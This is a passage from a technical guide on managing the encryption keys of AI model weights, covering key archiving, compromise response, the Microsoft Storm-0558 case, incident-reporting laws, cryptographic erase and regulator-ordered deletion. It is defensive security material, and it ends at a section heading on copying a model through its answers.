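Some developers intend to keep models long after they stop offering them. Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include the value of old models to users and researchers and, more speculatively, the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences about being replaced.

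The constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude allows an exception to preserving model weights in extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete them. It also says Anthropic will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist.

A retired model may still be running, so its key may not be ready to archive. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. If the model's weights are encrypted, their key is still used daily and needs a backup. Anthropic hasn't promised to keep every retired model available, and if no server runs a model, its key only needs to be archived.

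The risk of losing shares adds up over decades. If each of five holders has a 5% chance of losing their share in any one year, and nobody checks the shares for 20 years, a 3-of-5 key has a 75% chance of being unrecoverable. If the developer checks every year and replaces any missing shares, the chance over the same 20 years is 2.3%. Regular checks therefore matter far more than the choice between 2-of-3 and 3-of-5.

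When a holder leaves, the developer can issue a new set of shares for the same key, calculated with new random numbers. Old shares can't be combined with new ones, but any three old shares can still rebuild the key. The developer therefore has to collect and destroy the old set, or former employees could eventually hold enough old shares between them to rebuild the key.

Besides the key, someone in 2046 would also need a device that can read the storage media, software that can parse the encrypted file's format, and the code that runs the model. Barker and Barker list the loss of old software and hardware among the situations organisations should plan for. The developer should archive the source code and a plain description of the file format, along with a few test prompts and the model's expected outputs. It should also move the files to new media every few years, and re-encrypt or rewrap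 them if an algorithm weakens.

For the developer's promise to outlast the company, people or institutions outside it need to hold some of the key shares. SP 800-57 allows a trusted third party to maintain an archive, so the developer could give one of five shares to a university and another to a national library. If rebuilding the key takes three shares, these two institutions couldn't do it by themselves, but they could with one former employee who holds a share if the company closed. The agreement should state when they may rebuild the key and who may then run the model, since creditors might regard the weights as an asset to sell.

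The right threshold may change as a model ages. If free models have long outperformed it, theft matters less than loss, and lowering the threshold from 3-of-5 to 2-of-5 would make loss almost 40 times less likely at the 5% rate. For a model that could still help someone build a weapon, the developer should keep the higher threshold and rely on yearly checks.

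## Responding to a compromised key

Changing keys does not help once a thief has both a model file and its key. After a leak, the developer's most urgent task is therefore to keep the thief from getting whichever one is still missing. The developer then has to work out whether the thief already had both.

### Kinds of compromise

Theft is only one way to compromise a key. In the Revision 6 draft of SP 800-57, Barker and Barker describe five kinds of failure, after which nobody can trust the key to provide the security it should. In the worked example, they could look like this:

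| What fails | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The key's secrecy | A debugging tool writes DEK-001 to a log | Anyone with the log and the file can read the full model |
| Its integrity or availability | Someone overwrites or deletes the wrapped copy of DEK-502 | The last checkpoint won't decrypt without a backup of the key |
| Its link to a use | A policy error lets the customer's server unwrap DEK-001 | The customer gets a key to the full 16-bit model |
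| Its link to an owner | The KMS lists an intruder's public key as an inference server's | The KMS sends DEKs to the intruder |
| Its link to other information | The inventory names the wrong file for DEK-003 | An administrator may destroy a key that the developer still needs |

A stolen symmetric key also lets the thief encrypt data of their choosing. Someone with DEK-001 and permission to write to the storage buckets could replace the model with a sabotaged one, and every GCM tag would still match. The servers therefore have to stop accepting the old DEK even if the developer is certain nobody copied the weights.

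### Revocation and the recovery plan

Under the draft, anyone who suspects a compromise is responsible for reporting it, so an engineer who notices an odd file on an inference server needs to know whom to call.

Once the developer has stopped encrypting with a compromised key and revoked it, the developer may use the key only to decrypt data it already protected, and the people who use that data must know the risks. For a model file, the main risk is that whoever stole the key has altered the file. The developer should check that the decrypted file's hash matches the one recorded before encryption, and only then encrypt the file under a new key.

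In theory, the developer could revoke a symmetric key by deleting it from the KMS, but Barker and Barker note that organisations more commonly add it to a compromised key list, which leaves a record for auditors. Everyone who shares the key also needs a notice that identifies it (without including the key itself) and gives the date, time and reason for the revocation. If many parties share a key, a list published later may reach them too slowly, so the developer may need to have their contact details ready. The draft advises notifying only the affected parties, because the news could encourage others to exploit the compromise.

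The developer must also have a written compromise-recovery plan that is easy to get at. A plan stored only in the cloud account that the developer has just frozen fails that test, so someone should keep a copy elsewhere. The plan should cover:

- whom to notify, and what to tell them
- who carries out the recovery
- how to obtain and distribute new keys
- the inventory of all keys and where they are
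- how staff learn the procedures
- a policy that requires systems to check whether a key has been revoked
- how to confirm that every affected key has been replaced
- how to inspect the equipment and identify the data and signatures that the incident may have compromised

Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst kind. Some of the protective measures they recommend limit the damage even then, such as keeping keys in plaintext for as short a time as possible, preventing people from seeing them, and destroying them once they are no longer needed. The model loader can shorten the DEK's time in plaintext by wiping it as soon as the last chunk is decrypted. An intruder who takes over the server a week later would then find the weights there but not the DEK.

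The record of a destroyed key remains useful too. If someone finds a forgotten copy of DEK-003 on a backup tape in 2031, the record will show which checkpoint the key decrypts.

### Which secret leaked, and who could reach the file

The right response depends on which secret leaked, because each one leaves a thief with different things still to obtain.

| Leaked secret | What a thief still needs | First action | What to replace |
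| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEK | The encrypted file | Block reads of every copy of the file | The DEK and the encrypted file |
| KEK | A wrapped DEK and its file, often stored together | Block reads of every file and wrapped DEK under the KEK | The KEK, and any DEK whose wrapped copy the thief may have |
| Credential that can call the KMS | The file, its wrapped DEK and, if the KMS demands attestation, a TEE that passes | Disable the credential | The credential and every DEK it obtained |
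| Key that signs attestations | The file, its wrapped DEK and a connection to the KMS | Remove the machine from the KMS's list of approved processors | Every DEK that the KMS may have released on forged evidence |
| Key that signs model files | A way to put a file where servers will load it | Tell servers to reject its signatures | The key pair, and the signatures on genuine files |

Responding to a leaked KEK can take the most work. If KEK-2 leaks but nobody could have read the training archive, the developer only has to rewrap the 500 DEKs, delete the old wrapped copies and then destroy KEK-2. If a thief may have the wrapped DEKs but not the checkpoints, the developer has to re-encrypt all 7 PB, starting with the last checkpoint because it contains the finished model. Re-encrypting the ten most recent checkpoints takes about 19 hours.

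If a credential is stolen, the KMS log shows which DEKs the thief obtained, as long as the thief couldn't edit the log. If the credential allowed changes to the access policy, the developer should also look for permissions the thief granted to other accounts, because disabling the stolen credential won't remove them.

A stolen model-signing key casts doubt on every file it signed, though it doesn't decrypt anything. Barker and Barker give the example of a message that arrives on day 1, signed with a key that leaks on day 15. The recipient can still trust the message if they have held it since before the leak. Similarly, the developer can trust a model file whose hash appears in a protected record older than the leak, and sign it again with a new key.

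The developer then checks whether the attacker could have reached the encrypted file. The attacker may have copied it long before getting the key, so the storage logs have to go back to the day the developer created the file. For DEK-001 that is March 2026. If the logs cover only the last 30 days, the developer can't rule out a copy made in April. The developer also has to check backups, snapshots and forgotten copies.

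| Could the attacker reach the key? | Could the attacker reach the file? | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Re-encrypt under a new DEK and delete every old copy of the file |
| No | Yes | Re-encrypt under a new DEK and destroy every copy of the old DEK |
| Yes | Yes | Treat the weights as stolen |

In the last case, the developer has to plan for someone else running the model. It should still replace the keys to protect later versions and any files the thief hasn't reached.

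If the logs don't show whether the attacker reached both the key and the encrypted model, the developer should assume that they did. This will sometimes be wrong, and a false alarm can worry customers and create weeks of unnecessary work. The developer can reduce these harms by stating exactly what it knows, for example that an intruder had the key and could have read the storage bucket, but that the logs show no large download.

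### The first six hours

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Sunday an alert shows that someone used the quantisation job's credential to fetch DEK-001 ten minutes earlier, when no job was scheduled. The job runs on an ordinary server, so the KMS didn't demand an attestation. The developer could respond in this order:

1. By 2:15, block reads from the four storage buckets, disable the credential and suspend DEK-001. The buckets come first because the intruder has the DEK and may already be downloading the file. At 10 gigabits per second, 2 TB takes 27 minutes.
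2. By 2:45, copy the KMS, storage and network logs to an account that the intruder can't reach. Capture the quantisation server's memory before anyone restarts it.
3. By 3:30, use the inventory to list the affected files. DEK-001 opens the four regional copies. The quantisation job also made the customer's 4-bit copy, so its server once held DEK-002, and the investigation has to cover that key too.
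4. By 5:00, generate a new DEK, encrypt a verified copy of the model under it, test the result and send it to the four regions.
5. From 5:00, move the servers to the new file in groups. Clear the old DEK and any cached model file from each one.
6. By 7:00, notify the owners of every job that has received DEK-001, and revoke the key if nobody can explain the request.
7. By 8:00, decide which parts of the service can return to normal.

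Suspending the DEK does little harm at first, because the running servers already have the weights in memory. If each of the 200 servers restarts about once a week, only about seven will go down in six hours. The developer should postpone planned restarts and updates until the new file is ready.

Stopping a download halfway protects only the part that has not been copied. The file consists of chunks that decrypt separately, so an intruder with the DEK and half the file can read half the weights. That may not be enough to run the model, but the intruder could download the rest later.

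The memory capture in step 2 may contain DEK-001 or the decrypted weights, so it needs the same protection as the originals, an entry in the inventory and a destruction date.

Before wrapping the new DEK, the developer must check that the intruder can't use KEK-1, or the new key will leak too. Barker and Barker mention distributing spare keys in advance to restore service faster, but warn that one incident could compromise both the working keys and the spares. A model owner has little need for spares because an HSM generates a new DEK almost instantly.

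The notices can wait until step 6 because the holders are the developer's own jobs, and the KMS has already cut off their access. A human owner may be able to explain the request sooner, so the investigator should call the quantisation team as soon as the buckets are closed.

Whether to keep the service running depends mostly on whether the intruder could have reached the inference servers. If only the quantisation server was affected, the service can stay up and users need never notice the incident. If the intruder may control some inference servers, those servers could still be leaking weights or customers' prompts, so the developer should shut them down even if that causes an outage. The recovery plan should name the person who can order this shutdown at any hour.

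### When the copy is at a customer's site

A leak of DEK-002 is different because the customer's staff already have the 4-bit file. If the leak is inside the customer's organisation, the attacker could reach both the key and the file, so the developer should treat that copy as stolen from the start.

The developer can't freeze the customer's storage or save the customer's logs, so it has to notify the customer first instead of near the end. The customer can then disconnect the server and preserve the evidence. If the customer is a suspect, the developer should save its own records of key releases and contact its lawyers before notifying the customer, because the warning could prompt someone to delete the evidence on site.

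The developer can immediately refuse further requests for DEK-002. A server that has already loaded the model will keep running it. If the developer uses OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, the server will do so at least until its next renewal. Refusing requests does not affect a copy outside the TEE.

The last step is to issue a new key. The developer shouldn't encrypt the file again and send it until it knows how the old key leaked, because the new key could leak the same way. The customer may depend on the model, so the contract should state how long the developer may withhold a new key during an investigation. During that time, the developer could let the customer use the model on the developer's own servers.

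### The theft of a Microsoft signing key

In 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, describes the attack in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and the Board links to China, got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

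The key signed the tokens that prove to Microsoft's servers that a user has logged in, so anyone who had it could forge a token. Microsoft created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. The company delayed the retirement, and because it stopped rotating keys manually that year, the key stayed in service. It had no system to warn staff about the age of active keys. The Board concluded that the hackers' key would have been invalid in 2023 if Microsoft had rotated its keys, manually or automatically, or had an alert about ageing keys.

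A separate flaw made the theft much worse. The key was for consumer accounts, but some of Microsoft's software didn't check whether a token came from a consumer key or an enterprise key. One stolen key could therefore open almost any mailbox in Microsoft's Exchange Online service.

Analysts at the State Department, rather than Microsoft, detected the intrusion a month after the first known break-in. They used a rule they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule needed a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. It had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated the new alerts and called Microsoft on 16 June 2023. A model owner can write a similar rule that compares every DEK request with the inventory.

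Microsoft took another ten days to work out which secret had leaked. The company first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices. On its early advice, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting devices from victims, which did not help. On 26 June, Microsoft found that the hackers had signed their tokens with the 2016 key.

Microsoft revoked the key and cleared cached data from other systems so that tokens made with the key stopped working. It also fixed the flaw and replaced other signing keys with new ones generated on infrastructure it considered safer. The hackers switched to phishing almost immediately, which suggested they had lost their access. Because Microsoft no longer signed anything with the revoked key, any further use of it had to come from the hackers, which helped the investigation. A KMS can provide a similar warning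 if it refuses and logs every request for a revoked DEK.

Revocation worked so well because every forged token had to pass through Microsoft's servers, but a thief who decrypts a stolen model doesn't have to contact the developer.

Nobody has established how or when the hackers got the key, and Microsoft didn't have the logs to find out. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including some that involved an insider or a quantum computer. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, which was that a crashed signing system had saved the key in a file of its memory contents, and the hackers had reached that file through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a file containing the key, but corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

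The Cyber Safety Review Board considers the loss of a key by unknown means far more serious than an explained loss, because the company can't tell whether it has fixed the weakness that exposed the key. The hackers may also have taken other keys. A developer that replaces DEK-001 without learning how it leaked faces the same uncertainty, and should consider replacing every key that the same systems handled.

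Some victims also ignored Microsoft's notices because they took them for spam. A developer that has to tell a customer about a leaked key should call a named contact whose number it already has.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) reports that the company has since moved these keys to HSMs with automatic rotation, and moved the service that signs consumer tokens into confidential virtual machines, a type of TEE. By November 2025, about 95% of the machines that sign enterprise tokens had moved too, according to Microsoft. The company also began keeping security logs for at least two years. It can't confirm which route the hackers used, so these changes address the ones it suspects. A later progress report, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), says that the company has learned to validate its basic controls continuously instead of auditing them periodically. In 2021, a daily check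 of key ages would have flagged the 2016 key.

### When a developer must report a theft

Three sets of rules for advanced AI models require developers to report serious incidents, but they treat the theft of weights differently.

| Rules | Who must report | Does a theft of weights count? | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
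| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | If it meets the Act's definition of a critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after the developer learns of it |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A developer should read the Act's definition instead of assuming it matches California's.

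California's law covers the model in the worked example only if training it took more than 10^26 operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 1 trillion parameters, all of them active, passes that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

Under the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the theft of a full model does not by itself have to be reported if nobody gets hurt. Harm from what the law calls a catastrophic risk must also be reported, such as a single incident in which a stolen model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or carries out an unsupervised cyberattack that causes over $1 billion in damage. Such harm may occur months after the theft.

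The 24-hour rule has a similar gap. It applies only to a "critical safety incident", and a theft doesn't count as one until somebody has died or been injured. Read literally, the law doesn't require a developer to warn anyone within a day of learning that a thief is about to use the stolen model in an attack, though a responsible developer would call the police anyway.

The EU Code is much more useful as an early warning because signatories must report stolen weights even if they have caused no injury. A developer that operates in all three places should plan for the shortest deadline that could apply and record when it first learned of each incident. A leaked key alone may not trigger any of these duties, but it can lead to an investigation that does.

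A first report to California needs to include only the date of the incident, a short description, the reason it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, so it can file before finishing its investigation. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which removes one reason to delay.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer announces a probable cause of a key compromise and then finds no evidence for it, as Microsoft did, it should correct the announcement promptly.

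## Destroying keys and proving that a model is gone

Overwriting the developer's 7 PB of checkpoints at 2 GB per second would take about 40 days, and on rented storage it might miss some of the physical copies. Destroying the keys, which NIST calls cryptographic erase, is much quicker and leaves every encrypted copy unreadable. However, it fails if even one copy of a 32-byte key survives.

### When cryptographic erase works

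*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the July 2025 draft of Revision 2 of NIST's SP 800-88, sorts methods of removing data into three groups. The final version replaced the 2014 edition that September. "Clear" prevents recovery through the device's normal interface. "Purge" also prevents recovery with laboratory techniques but may leave the device usable, while "destroy" makes the device unusable as well. Cryptographic erase, which destroys the key to encrypted data, is a purge technique. For cloud storage it may be the only practical one, since customers can't get at the disks.

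Cryptographic erase requires the developer to have encrypted the data before storing it. If plaintext reached the device first, or nobody knows whether it did, the draft advises against relying on this method. For example, destroying DEK-001 doesn't affect the plaintext cache that the developer found on an inference server. Deleting or overwriting the cache file may not remove the data either, because flash drives have spare cells that ordinary write commands can't reach. The developer should purge or destroy the whole drive.

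Destroying a key means destroying every copy, including backups and copies that someone else keeps. For KEK-2, these are the copies in the HSMs, any wrapped exports and the five smart cards. It is safer to destroy all five cards. Destroying three would be enough in theory, since the two remaining shares reveal nothing, but a holder may have copied a card.

The encryption also has to be strong, because someone without the key can still try to break the key or the algorithm, whichever is weaker. If the developer destroys a KEK and leaves the wrapped DEKs in storage, the wrapping has to be as strong as the file encryption. An RSA KEK is a poor choice here because future quantum computers may be able to break RSA.

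A KMS keeps keys outside the storage device. NIST (2025) lists, among the changes in its final version, guidance on when such externally managed keys are potentially acceptable.

### Before the key goes

Suppose the developer wants to retire its model for good. KEK-1 wraps only DEK-001 and DEK-002, so destroying it covers the full model and the 4-bit copy. But the last checkpoint contains the same weights, and the one before it is nearly as good. The developer has to decide how many late checkpoints count as "the model" before it destroys anything. It could then proceed like this:

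1. Ask the owner of every job in the inventory, and every customer with a licence, whether they still need the model. Check public promises too, such as a commitment to preserve retired weights.
2. Ask the lawyers about retention periods and legal holds. A legal hold is an instruction to preserve possible evidence for a lawsuit or investigation, and a model that someone blames for an injury could be evidence.
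3. Shut down every server that runs the model and clear its memory and caches.
4. Disable the key and watch the logs for refused requests.
5. Get a second person's approval, then schedule the key's destruction in the KMS.
6. When the waiting period ends, destroy the backups and shares. Keeping them until then leaves a way back from a mistake.
7. Try to load an encrypted file by the normal route, and again by the recovery procedure. Both attempts should fail.
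8. Delete the encrypted files, scan storage for other copies, and write the record.

Step 4 can take months. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* gives the example of a quarterly process, for which the key should stay disabled until the process has completed successfully. Google adds that such checks can't guarantee nobody needs the key. For archived checkpoints, the developer has to rely on the inventory and the owners' answers instead.

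### Waiting periods in the cloud

The large cloud providers make customers wait before a key is destroyed, because an administrator may delete it by mistake or out of malice. During the wait, nobody can use the key, but an authorised person can restore it. The waiting periods below come from AWS (Amazon's cloud division), Google Cloud's *Key version states* and Microsoft.

| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault |
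| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default wait | 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Permitted range | 7 to 30 days | 24 hours to 120 days; no minimum for import-only keys | 7 to 90 days |
| When the customer chooses it | At each deletion | When creating the key | When creating the vault |
| How to undo a deletion | Cancel it, then re-enable the key | Restore the key version, then re-enable it | Recover the key |
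| After the wait | Deletion may take up to 24 hours more | Key material may stay in Google's systems for up to 45 days | The service purges the key |

In Azure, anyone with the separate "purge" permission can destroy a deleted key immediately, without waiting 90 days, unless the customer has turned on purge protection, which is off by default. A developer that relies on the wait should turn on purge protection and give the delete and purge permissions to different people.

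On AWS, the console shows when each key was last used, and the customer can set an alarm for any attempt to use a key during the waiting period before deletion. AWS also logs both the request to delete a key and the deletion itself. An alert on the request is worth having, because the 30-day grace period only helps if someone notices that deletion has been requested.

Deleting a key through a cloud provider does not always destroy every copy. If a customer keeps its AWS keys in a dedicated cluster of HSMs, backups of the cluster may still contain the deleted key, and the customer has to delete those backups itself. If the key is in the customer's own external key manager, deleting it in AWS KMS only removes the connection to it, and the key itself remains. The same is true of keys that a Google customer manages by hand in an external system.

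A customer that imported its own key material into AWS KMS can delete just that material and later import it again, so this doesn't count as destruction while another copy exists. Deleting the whole KMS key is irreversible. For a symmetric key, AWS ties each ciphertext to the KMS key that made it, so a new KMS key with the same material can't decrypt the old ciphertexts. Keeping a copy of the KEK therefore doesn't protect a developer against accidental deletion of the KMS key. For that, the developer needs a second wrapped copy of each DEK, under a recovery key outside AWS.

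### Deleting one checkpoint and losing 500

Suppose the developer wants to destroy only the first checkpoint. An administrator looks up the file, sees that KEK-2 protects it and schedules KEK-2 for deletion in 30 days. AWS KMS doesn't record which ciphertexts a key protects, so the console can't show that 499 other checkpoints depend on KEK-2. The alarm doesn't go off because no job reads the archive that month. After 30 days, all 7 PB are unreadable. If KEK-2 was in the developer's own HSMs, three of the smart cards can restore it, provided nobody destroyed them as part of the same procedure.

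The administrator should have destroyed DEK-003 by deleting every wrapped copy of it. These copies are hard to find because the developer backs them up in several places. As long as KEK-2 exists, one forgotten copy is enough to decrypt the checkpoint.

A more reliable method is to rewrap the other 499 DEKs under a new KEK, test them, and only then destroy KEK-2. Every stray wrapped copy of DEK-003 is then useless. But a single mistake in the rewrapping could make another checkpoint unrecoverable, so the developer should test all 499 DEKs and not just a sample. A developer that expects to delete checkpoints in batches could give each batch its own KEK from the start.

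### A destroyed key and a model that still runs

Suppose the developer destroys KEK-1 and its backups but skips step 3. The KMS can no longer supply DEK-001, but all 200 inference servers are still answering users from the weights in their memory, so the administrator is wrong to report that the model is gone. AWS warns of this effect in its own services, where deleting a KMS key doesn't affect data until something next needs that key to decrypt a data key.

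If the servers restart at random, about once a week on average, the expected share that have not restarted after t days is e^(−t/7). After 30 days that is 1.4%, or about three servers. If a badly built loader also kept DEK-001 in memory, anyone who controls one of those servers could still decrypt the stored file.

The inventory shows which other machines have received the DEK and need clearing. The customer's server is harder to clear because the developer can't switch it off. Either the customer must shut it down and confirm this in writing, or the developer needs a contract and software that make the model stop when its authorisation runs out.

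### What the developer can prove

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish between verification, checking whether the erasing operation finished properly, and validation, checking whether it put the data out of reach. A KMS log helps with verification because it shows that a particular account requested KEK-1's destruction and that the service reported carrying it out. The log can't show whether another copy of the key exists, because copying a key leaves no mark on the original. It also can't show whether someone had already saved the plaintext weights.

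Even a report of success may not prove that a key was destroyed. In the draft's sample statement for the maker of an encrypting drive, a drive that finds a defect where it stores a key tries to rewrite that location, then reports success as long as everything else worked.

Evidence of destruction is strongest for a KEK that an HSM generated and never exported, because the developer can account for the HSM and its backups, which should hold the only copies. It is weaker for a DEK, which leaves the KMS in plaintext each time a server loads the model. An honest statement of destruction would list the keys and backups the developer destroyed, the machines it cleared, and the storage it searched without finding another copy. A customer or auditor should be wary of a certificate that states that no copy exists anywhere.

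For storage devices, the draft recommends a certificate that gives the serial number, the method and tool, and who checked the result, how, when and where. A record for a key can follow the same pattern, with the key's identifier in place of the serial number. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that the value of these certificates depends on how well an organisation tracked its devices beforehand. Without good tracking, they show only that it sanitised the devices listed. Similarly, 502 perfect destruction records don't show that a team destroyed every key if it created a 503rd DEK and never recorded it.

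SP 800-57 allows an organisation to keep records about a key, such as its identifier, type, dates and history, after destroying it. This is safe because the records don't help anyone rebuild the key. They let an auditor see who approved the destruction, and they help an investigator if the developer later learns that the key leaked while it was in use.

Once the developer destroys the keys, any remaining encrypted files are protected only while the encryption algorithm remains secure, and the developer can't re-encrypt them with a stronger one. Deleting the encrypted files as well reduces the number of files exposed to this risk. For old backup tapes and copies the developer can't reach, destroying the key may be the only option.

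### When a regulator orders deletion

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required several companies to delete models they built with improperly obtained data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. According to Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*, the agency first imposed it in its 2019 final order against Cambridge Analytica.

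The second case, in 2021, involved Everalbum, which ran a photo app and developed facial recognition. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to "delete or destroy" any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with illegally collected user data. The company, by then called Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done so. The FTC required sworn statements confirming the deletion of users' photos and face recognition data.

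In 2022, WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case over an app that collected children's data. The settlement required them to destroy the models built from that data and confirm the destruction in a sworn statement under penalty of perjury (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information*, 2022). Mintz lists later settlements with the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

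It is unclear whether destroying the keys would satisfy such an order, because the wording that the two law firms quote doesn't mention encryption. A company could argue that a model nobody can decrypt has been destroyed, and NIST's acceptance of cryptographic erase supports that argument, but an agency could answer that the company still has the file. The phrase "in whole or in part" is a bigger problem, because it seems to cover checkpoints, quantised copies and fine-tuned versions as well as the model in service. Destroying KEK-1 would leave all of the developer's checkpoints readable. Someone also has to swear that the company has destroyed every affected model, and a KMS log is weak evidence of that.

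The safest course is to destroy the keys and delete the encrypted files, and to get the agency's written agreement for any copy whose files can't be deleted. If a legal hold covers the same model, the company should ask the agency or court which duty takes priority before it destroys anything.

The provider's waiting period can also use up most or all of a 90-day deadline. With Google's defaults, the wait and the final clearing of its systems can take 75 days, which would leave the developer about two weeks to find the copies and shut down the servers. In an Azure vault with purge protection and the default waiting period, the wait alone takes all 90 days. The developer can't shorten either wait afterwards, because it set them when it created the key or vault. Deleting the encrypted files early would make the developer less dependent on the provider's timetable.

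The remedy is severe. The lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel note that many complex models took years and millions of dollars to develop and aren't easy to replace. They expected the FTC to keep seeking the remedy until a court ruled that it exceeded the agency's authority, and they point out that the FTC can often obtain settlement terms that a court might not order.

New deletion orders now look less likely. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose AI service wrote customer reviews, partly on that ground. A company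 under an earlier deletion order still has to comply unless the FTC changes that order.

### Whether to destroy old models

A model that no longer exists can't be stolen, and nobody has to maintain its files and keys. Destruction also makes sense when a licence ends, or when a model was trained on data that the developer had no right to keep. Old models may be more dangerous than their abilities suggest if they lack the safeguards of newer ones.

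There are also reasons to keep a model, since destruction is permanent and training a replacement is expensive. Researchers may want to compare an old model with its successors, or find out when a fault first appeared. If a model is found to have caused harm, investigators may need to run it again, and a developer that destroyed it early may appear to be hiding something.

These reasons apply to some of the developer's 505 copies more than others. Researchers, courts and former users are most likely to ask for the finished model, which takes up only 2 TB. The customer's 4-bit copy has no value to the developer once the licence ends and is the most exposed to theft, so the developer should destroy it first. The developer could then destroy 490 of the checkpoints, or 98% of the archive, and keep every fiftieth one. The remaining 10 files would take up 140 TB and preserve a rough history of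 the training run.

The developer can shut down the finished model's servers, delete the copies in three of the four regions, and take the KEK offline, with different people holding its shares. Because the developer could still destroy the model later, it has good reason to wait if it is unsure.

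## What encryption does not protect

A developer can manage its keys correctly from generation to destruction and still lose control of its model. Keys determine who can turn an encrypted file into usable weights. They don't protect weights that someone has already decrypted, or stop outsiders from training their own model on the protected model's answers. They also can't show that the file holds the model the developer meant to deploy.

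### Plaintext during training

An inference server keeps decrypted weights in memory for as long as it runs, but a trusted execution environment (TEE) can isolate them there. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) says that TEEs could in principle protect a model through its whole life, but that they are harder to use for training than for inference. Using them for training requires bigger changes to the infrastructure and makes it harder for engineers to debug and train the model.

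A TEE is harder to use for training than for inference. An inference server loads a finished model once and then runs the same program for weeks. In training, the optimiser changes every weight at every step, and thousands of accelerators constantly exchange the results. The protected area has to include all those accelerators and the links between them, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic left out of their design for inference. Engineers also change the training code often, and each change produces a new hash that someone has to approve before the KMS will release a key. When a run goes wrong, they want to attach a debugger and look at the weights, which a TEE blocks.

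Many people therefore work with plaintext. Shah and colleagues point out that many teams are involved in collecting data, training a model and refining it, so many people get access to the weights. In the worked example, this access continues for six months, across 500 checkpoints. The quantisation job then decrypts the model again on an ordinary server, and researchers who study how the model works also need the weights.

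Each of these uses can leave a plaintext copy behind. If an engineer decrypts a checkpoint to investigate a fault, that night's backup of the server may include the plaintext, and the team that runs the backups may keep it for years. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn about insecure backups of this kind. Rotating or destroying KEK-2 does not protect the plaintext in the backup.

For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention the much stricter option of isolating the weights from the start of training, so that even their owner can't read them directly. Shah and colleagues would limit how many people can access the weights without someone else's approval, and they want to provide interfaces so that engineers can still do their normal work. For example, an engineer could submit a training job and get back error curves and summary statistics, but never the weights. Somebody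 has to build such an interface and keep extending it, because engineers who can't do their job through it will ask for an exception.

### Leaks by people who have permission

In early 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. On 3 March, a week after applications opened, someone posted a download link for the model on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through AI communities, according to the news article *Meta ai language model llama leak online misuse*. Encrypting the files would have made little difference, because approved researchers needed usable weights and Meta would have had to give them the key.

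The French developer Mistral had a similar experience in January 2024, when an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to the sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was a quantised copy of an older Mistral model and that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The case closely resembles that of the 4-bit copy at the customer's site in the worked example. However carefully the developer handles DEK-002, that does not stop a customer who can get at the plaintext from leaking it.

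Mensch also said that the leaked copy had a watermark. A developer can watermark a model by making small changes to its weights, or to how it answers certain prompts, that differ for each customer. If each customer has a separate DEK, the developer can tell whose key leaked, but decrypted weights bear no trace of the DEK. A watermark may survive decryption, so it can help the developer identify the source of a leak. It can't bring the copy back, and fine-tuning the model may damage the watermark.

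Publicly reported incidents since then have involved other material. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking AI trade secrets and passing them to two companies in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In March 2026, nearly 3,000 internal Anthropic documents became public because the company's content management system published uploaded files by default, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning*.

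If a bucket of model files became public by mistake, strangers would get only ciphertext, provided that the developer had encrypted the files itself. Many storage services encrypt their disks automatically, but they also decrypt automatically for anyone with permission to read, so a public setting can undo that protection. Encryption cannot prevent an accidental leak by an engineer whose job includes decrypting the model, because that engineer has both the file and permission to use its key.

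### Copying part of a model through its answers

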